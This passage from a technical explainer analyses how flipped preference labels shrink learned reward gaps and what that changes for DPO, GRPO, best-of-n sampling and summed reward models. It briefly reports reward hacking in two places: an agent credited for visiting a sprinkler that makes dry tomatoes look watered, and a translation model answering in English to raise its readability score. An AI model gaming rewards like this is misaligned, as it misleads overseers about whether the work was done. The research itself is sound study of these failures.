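All these factors describe random error, but a model with many parameters and little data can also be wrong on average. In logistic regression, such a model usually overestimates effects because it fits chance patterns that separate the labels. This bias counteracts the shrinkage from label flips, so the fitted reward gaps in a small data set may be too small or too large.

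Guerrier, Karemera and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach for Simulation-Based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings*, correct both kinds of bias together. Their method starts from the ordinary estimate, simulates data as if that estimate were true and refits the model. It adds the difference between the original and refitted estimates to the current estimate, then repeats. With a known flip rate of 10% and unlimited simulated labels, a true gap of 1 first gives a fitted gap of 0.78. Simulating from 0.78 gives 0.61, so the next estimate is 0.78 + (0.78 − 0.61), or about 0.94 using unrounded values. The next two are 0.98 and 1.00. With smaller simulated samples, the method also removes small-sample bias, but the simulation has to include flips at the right rate.

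### An experiment with handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues tested several losses on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The reward of an image is its digit, so an 8 has a reward 3 higher than a 5. They drew 10,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, flipped a known share at random, and trained a small image-recognition network for 100 passes through the data. They then measured how often the network scored the larger digit higher in 1,000 new pairs.

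The table shows averages over five training runs. The second column gives the share of training labels that favour the larger digit. That share is a calculation, not a result from the paper, and it assumes that all ten digits are equally common.

| Flip rate | Correct training labels | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% |
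| 0.2 | 74.9% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |

Accuracy with the logistic loss fell from 89.8% to 58.3% across these flip rates, staying within 2.5 percentage points of the labels' accuracy. With unlimited data and random pairs, a model trained with this loss would rank the digits correctly at all of these rates.

There were enough labels to rank the ten digits. A model that could already read the images would only have to learn that order, and each digit appears in about 2,000 comparisons. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, such a model would order about 97% of pairs correctly. The network's difficulty must therefore lie in learning to read the images from noisy labels.

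Memorisation is probably part of the explanation. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if the pairs are drawn from these at random, about 84% of the images used appear in only one pair. The comparison graph then has hardly any loops, so a network that recognises individual images could give them scores that agree with every label, including the flipped ones.

At a flip rate of 40%, memorising all the labels lowers the average logistic loss by up to 0.69 compared with predicting a tie for every pair, while predicting the true label probabilities lowers it by at most 0.02. A network trained for 100 epochs has many opportunities to memorise the labels.

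The sigmoid and ramp losses reduce the pressure on a network to memorise wrong labels. If a network has learned enough about digits to put an image ahead by 3 but the label reverses that order, the slope of the logistic loss is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. The slope of the sigmoid loss is 0.05 and that of the ramp loss is zero, so the label has little or no effect on the network. This difference in training could explain the better results with both losses without relying on their guarantees for unlimited data.

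A shortage of data cannot fully explain the logistic result, because the sigmoid loss did 10 points better with the same number of labels. But the experiment doesn't separate memorisation from the other effects of a finite sample. A network may learn poor visual features from noisy labels without memorising any of them, and the choice of loss could affect that too. Measuring accuracy on the flipped training labels after each epoch would help distinguish these explanations, as would repeating the experiment with ten times as many pairs. The close match with label accuracy fits memorisation, but it could be partly a coincidence, since the network scores images one at a time and can't simply repeat the label of a similar pair.

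The best possible score is also unclear. It would be 100% if the test labels always marked the larger digit, and about 91.4% if they were Bradley–Terry samples without flips. In the second case, the sigmoid and ramp losses would already have reached the maximum at a flip rate of zero. Flips in the test labels can't explain the decline, because at a 40% flip rate they would have limited every loss's score to about 58%.

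### Experiments with language models

Developers usually train language models on preference data for only one or a few epochs, which leaves less opportunity to memorise labels. Nishimori and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model for one epoch on 20,000 comparisons, and used another model to judge how often its answers were better than reference answers. Raising the flip rate from zero to 40% lowered this win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic HH with ordinary DPO, and from 85.8% to 82.1% with the sigmoid loss. These declines are much smaller than those on MNIST, but the MNIST results measure ranking accuracy, not win rate.

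The corrected loss gave no advantage in this test, although it used the true flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 79.7%, nearly the same as ordinary DPO's. However, the formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss on the reversed label where the correction should subtract it. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the printed formula, they tested a form of label smoothing, which makes predictions less confident, instead of the corrected loss.

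Chowdhury and colleagues found a clear benefit from the corrected loss in their own 2024 experiment. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, 40% of them with flipped labels, and used each one to train a language model. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which averaged 0.78 for the language model trained with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss and 0.99 with clean labels. The task was easier than most because the researchers kept only pairs with clearly different rewards. The classifier also determined every label before the flips, so any label that disagreed with it had been flipped.

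*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) covers a much wider range of data sizes. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using each comparison once. Bradley–Terry sampling without flips made 33.6% of the labels contradict the true rewards. The researchers then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and measured the improvement in true reward at the best number of answers.

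The improvement grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. The study's theory gives the same upper limit for both kinds of label, but the constant in its lower limit depends on the amount of noise. The researchers suggest that noisy labels follow the curve less closely because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

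If flips acted only as a loss of data, this slow growth would soften their effect. At a flip rate of 40%, 300,000 comparisons of close pairs are about as informative as 12,000 without flips. On an ideal √(log M) curve starting from zero, that loss reduces the improvement by only 14%. This is only a rough estimate, since the study did not test flips, and lopsided pairs would lose much more information.

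None of these language model results tests the shrinkage formula. Win rates and average rewards do not measure the learned gaps, and the scaling study divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation, which hides any overall shrinkage. A direct test would draw labels from a known reward, flip 10% of them and plot the learned gaps against the true ones on new pairs. If training follows the theory for unlimited data, the learned gaps should level off near 2.20. Memorisation would produce gaps well above 2.20 in size on the training pairs, many of them with the wrong sign.

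## What does a shrunken reward change when a policy is trained on it?

Label flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, so a developer can't undo the damage by changing one training setting, as they could if every gap shrank by the same proportion. As a result, the trained model may produce very bad responses too often. How much this matters depends on that setting and on whether the developer uses the rewards only to rank responses or also relies on their size.

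### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A policy is the language model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training raises the average reward of the policy's responses, but with no other constraint it tends to exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. Training maximises

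average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the known solution to this problem, in which each response y has probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

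For two responses with a reward gap of Δ, training multiplies the odds of the better one against the worse one by exp(Δ/β). With a gap of 1 and β = 1, the multiplier is 2.72. Halving β raises it to 7.39.

The solution depends only on the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward by 1−2ε has the same effect as keeping the true rewards and raising the penalty from β to β/(1−2ε). At a flip rate of 10%, training at β = 1 would give the policy that the true rewards give at β = 1.25, and lowering β to 0.8 would undo the change. A developer who doesn't know the flip rate could train at several values of β and keep the policy that performs best.

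### What a lower β cannot restore

This works for small reward gaps, which label flips multiply by almost exactly 1−2ε, but fails for large ones because the fitted gap has a ceiling. The table shows the odds multiplier for two responses, assuming unlimited direct comparisons between them.

| True gap | True rewards, β = 1 | 10% flips, β = 1 | 10% flips, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
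| 1 | 2.72 | 2.17 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 4.12 | 5.87 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 7.74 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 8.97 | 15.5 |

A true reward gap of 4 shrinks to 2.05, so at β = 1 the multiplier falls from 55 to about 8. Lowering β to 0.51 would bring it back to 55. But a true gap of 0.5 would then get a multiplier of 2.17 instead of 1.65, which overstates a slight preference.

Suppose the reference model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time and otherwise gives a good one whose true reward is 8 higher. Training at β = 1 on the true rewards would make the dangerous answer appear about once in 295,000 responses. With 10% of the preference labels flipped, it would still appear about once in 890.

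The ceiling matters much less when β is small. At β = 0.1, the largest possible multiplier is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which is enough to remove almost any bad response. But a low β also magnifies errors in the learned reward. A false reward gap of 0.2 changes the odds by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.1.

Flattening large reward gaps can sometimes help. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat an acceptable benchmark answer in 99% and 99.9% of comparisons. People may see little difference between them, but training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the slightly better one over the other by 10. They recommend replacing the reward r with log σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the benchmark's reward, which reduces the multiplier to 1.01. If labellers compare each response only with the benchmark, flipping 10% of the labels has a similar effect, reducing the multiplier to 1.08.

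Unlike the deliberate transformation, label noise also weakens the pressure to avoid the worst answers. For two answers that beat the benchmark in 1% and 0.1% of comparisons, the transformed reward keeps the multiplier at 10, while label flips again cut it to 1.08.

### When the algorithm rescales rewards

Shrinking the reward isn't equivalent to raising β in every training algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to a prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Uniform shrinkage would therefore have no effect, and a developer who lowered β to compensate would weaken the penalty unnecessarily.

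With groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. In larger groups, uneven shrinkage changes the advantages. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 4, 1 and 0, and the reward model learned the two higher rewards from comparisons with the worst response. With 10% of the labels flipped, the learned rewards are 2.05, 0.78 and 0. The middle response's advantage changes from −0.39 to −0.20, so training discourages it half as strongly.

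### Choosing the best of several samples

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n generated responses, requires no policy training. Sun and colleagues point out that it uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage alone does not change which response is kept.

With limited data, shrinkage can do harm indirectly. If two responses have true scores 4 and 6 above a poor answer's, and labellers compare each only with that answer, flipping 10% of the labels reduces those margins to 2.05 and 2.18. An estimation error of 0.13 is then enough to erase the true difference of 2.

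### Adding two reward models

Developers often train separate reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, then add the scores. Which response gets the highest total depends on the size of the gaps between responses' scores in each model, so different flip rates in the models' training labels can change which response ranks first.

Suppose response X's true safety reward is 2 higher than response Y's, and Y's true helpfulness reward is 1.5 higher than X's. The total then favours X by 0.5. If 20% of the safety labels and 5% of the helpfulness labels are flipped, X's lead in safety shrinks to 0.99 and Y's lead in helpfulness to 1.30. Each reward model still ranks the two responses correctly on its own quality, but the total now favours Y by 0.31. At β = 1, training on the true rewards would multiply the odds of X against Y by 1.65, while training on the shrunken rewards multiplies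 them by 0.73.

Dividing each gap by its own factor of 1−2ε gives 1.64 for safety and 1.44 for helpfulness, which puts X ahead again. Changing β cannot restore that lead, because it rescales both rewards by the same factor.

Even when flip rates are equal, label noise can change which response has the higher summed reward. Suppose labellers compare each response only with a benchmark answer. Response P wins 45% of its comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, while response Q wins 99% on helpfulness but only 0.1% on safety. P's true summed reward is 1.9 higher than Q's. With 10% of both sets of labels flipped, Q's estimated sum is 0.24 higher than P's, because the flips limit how negative Q's estimated safety reward can be.

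GRPO has a related problem when it adds rewards before rescaling the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. Without label noise, two rewards with equal standard deviations would each have a correlation of 0.71. If all the reward gaps are small, a 5% flip rate shrinks one reward's standard deviation to 90% of its true value, and a 20% flip rate shrinks the other's to 60%. The correlations then become 0.83 and 0.55.

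They propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for readability and one for accuracy. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60, and in one example the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Separate rescaling raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. An independent language model judge chose the resulting translations over the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO.

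*GDPO* (2026) also rescales rewards separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) adopted the same principle after finding that one of its two rewards dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten. The rewards in these studies differed in scale for reasons unrelated to flipped labels. Separate rescaling would also remove the proportional part of the shrinkage that flipped labels cause, but not the ceiling. It would discard real differences in spread too, so a quality on which responses hardly differ would have as much influence as one on which they differ greatly.

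### Thresholds and stated confidence

Suppose a company shows an answer to users only if its score is at least 1 above that of a standard reply. If 10% of the preference labels are flipped, an answer needs a true lead of 1.32 to pass. If the company raises the threshold to 2.5, no answer can pass, because a fitted gap from direct comparisons cannot exceed 2.20.

A threshold based on rank avoids this problem. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses to each prompt and set the threshold at the 85th percentile of their rewards. If label flips shrink the rewards without changing their order, the same responses stay above the threshold.

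Developers can also use the logistic function to convert a reward gap into a confidence. For a true gap of 4, a model trained on labels with 10% flips gives 88.6%. That figure correctly predicts how often recorded labels will favour the better response, but labellers prefer that response 98.2% of the time. The model's confidence would therefore look accurate when checked against more labels from the same source. A rule that sends every comparison below 90% confidence to a human reviewer would send all of them, because the 10% flips keep the model's confidence below 90% however large the true gap is.

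### A correct ranking guarantees some improvement

Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy can improve even if the learned rewards have the wrong size, as long as they rank all responses correctly. The policy that maximises the penalised objective then has a higher average true reward than the reference model, for any positive β. Their theorem assumes that at least two responses differ in true reward and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

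The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the learned reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This factor is larger for responses with higher learned rewards, so it is above 1 for some responses and below 1 for others. If the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, probability moves from worse responses to better ones.

The theorem gives no minimum for the improvement. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often and their true rewards differ by 4. At β = 1, training on the true rewards raises the average true reward by 1.93. With 10% of labels flipped, the gain is 1.54, and with 40% flipped, it is 0.39. A reward model that scored the better response only 0.001 higher would also satisfy the theorem, with a gain of just 0.001.

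A smaller β recovers most of the lost gain in this example. At β = 0.1, the gain is 2.00 with the true rewards and 1.92 with 40% flips. Nishimori and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their language model experiments, so shrinkage alone may have reduced the gain only slightly there. However, one pass through the data may not have brought their policy close to the theoretical solution.

A correct ranking is sufficient, but not necessary, for training to raise the average true reward. In the earlier chain of four responses with true rewards of 6, 5, 2.5 and 0, a 10% flip rate causes the learned rewards to rank the second-best response first. If the reference model produces all four equally often, its average true reward is 3.38. Training on the wrongly ordered rewards at β = 1 still raises this to 4.78, compared with 5.65 for the true rewards. Lowering β would concentrate the policy on the second-best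 response and bring the average close to 5, whereas training on the true rewards would bring it close to 6.

The theorem also concerns the finished policy, not how long training takes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3) as V, the variance of the learned reward across the initial policy's responses, shrinks. A simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response can train far more slowly on a reward that ranks every pair correctly than on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

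Label flips can reduce the variance of the learned reward across the initial policy's responses. Suppose the policy produces three equally likely responses whose true rewards are 4, 6 and 8 above that of a poor answer, and labellers compare each response only with that answer. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the learned rewards are 2.05, 2.18 and 2.19 above the poor answer's. The order is still correct, but the variance is about 620 times smaller, so the lower bound on training time is about 8.5 times larger. GRPO's rescaling would restore the spread, but it would magnify any errors in the learned rewards by the same factor.

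### An experiment with temperature

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tests how noisier labels affect a trained policy, varying the noise through temperature instead of label flips. Its method starts with a flawed, human-written reward function and learns a correction from preferences. In the test environment, an agent should water all the tomatoes in a small grid, but the original reward function also gives credit when the agent visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. Simulated labellers compare whole episodes.

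Raising the labellers' temperature from 1 to 1.1 did not affect the policy's performance, but raising it to 2 worsened it. Near a tie, temperatures of 1.1 and 2 correspond to flip rates of about 4.5% and 25%.

Rescaling the reward can't explain the decline, because the method has no penalty for leaving a reference model, so halving every reward would leave the best policy unchanged. One possible cause is statistical noise, since measuring a small gap equally well takes about four times as many labels at T = 2. Another is that the method adds its correction to a reward function whose scale is fixed. Labels at T = 2 imply gaps half as large, so the correction has to shrink the original reward as well as fix its errors, while a separate term in the loss discourages changes where the original reward already agrees with the labels. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and it covers only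 one small environment. The result also may not carry over to flips, which, unlike a temperature, put a ceiling on label accuracy.

### Correcting for the wrong flip rate

A developer who relies on the size of rewards may want to correct the reward gaps before training, but the correction requires an estimate of the flip rate. If the developer assumes 20% when the true rate is 10%, every preference margin ends up a third too large, because the flips multiplied it by 0.8 and the correction divides it by 0.6.

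| True gap | Uncorrected gap | Corrected for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.49 |
| 1.9 | 1.36 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 1.42 | no finite value |

Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped, but the developer fits a reward model that assumes 20% are. When one response's true reward is 1.95 higher than another's, it wins 80% of the recorded labels, the most that the assumed flip rate allows. No finite reward gap fits that win rate or a higher one. A policy trained on these rewards would treat a response whose true reward is 2 higher as if it were infinitely better, and if the developer adds this reward to others, it could outweigh them all.

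The corrected loss, which Nishimori and colleagues use in their proofs, has no minimum in these cases. For a true gap of 4, the assumed rate of 20% gives labels for the better response an average weight of 1.14 and labels for the worse one a weight of −0.14. Because the second weight is negative, making the worse response less likely to win lowers the loss, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The learned gap then depends on when training stops or on a limit built into the model. For example, Nishimori and colleagues limited scores to between −20 and 20 in their experiment with handwritten digits.

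Assuming too low a noise rate is safer than assuming too high a one. If the developer corrects for 5% of labels being flipped when 10% are, a true reward gap of 1 is estimated as 0.87 and a true gap of 4 as 2.56. Both estimates are too small, but they are closer to the truth than the uncorrected estimates of 0.78 and 2.05.

If the true rate is ε and the assumed rate is ε′, the critical gap is

log((1−ε−ε′)/|ε−ε′|).

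True reward gaps at or above a certain limit have no finite correction when the assumed flip rate is too high, and corrected gaps cannot exceed that same limit when the assumed rate is too low. Even assuming 11% when the true rate is 10% puts the limit at 4.37. Okabe and colleagues' method estimated a flip rate of 27.8% when the true rate was 20%, and correcting with that estimate would leave every true gap above 1.90 without a finite value.
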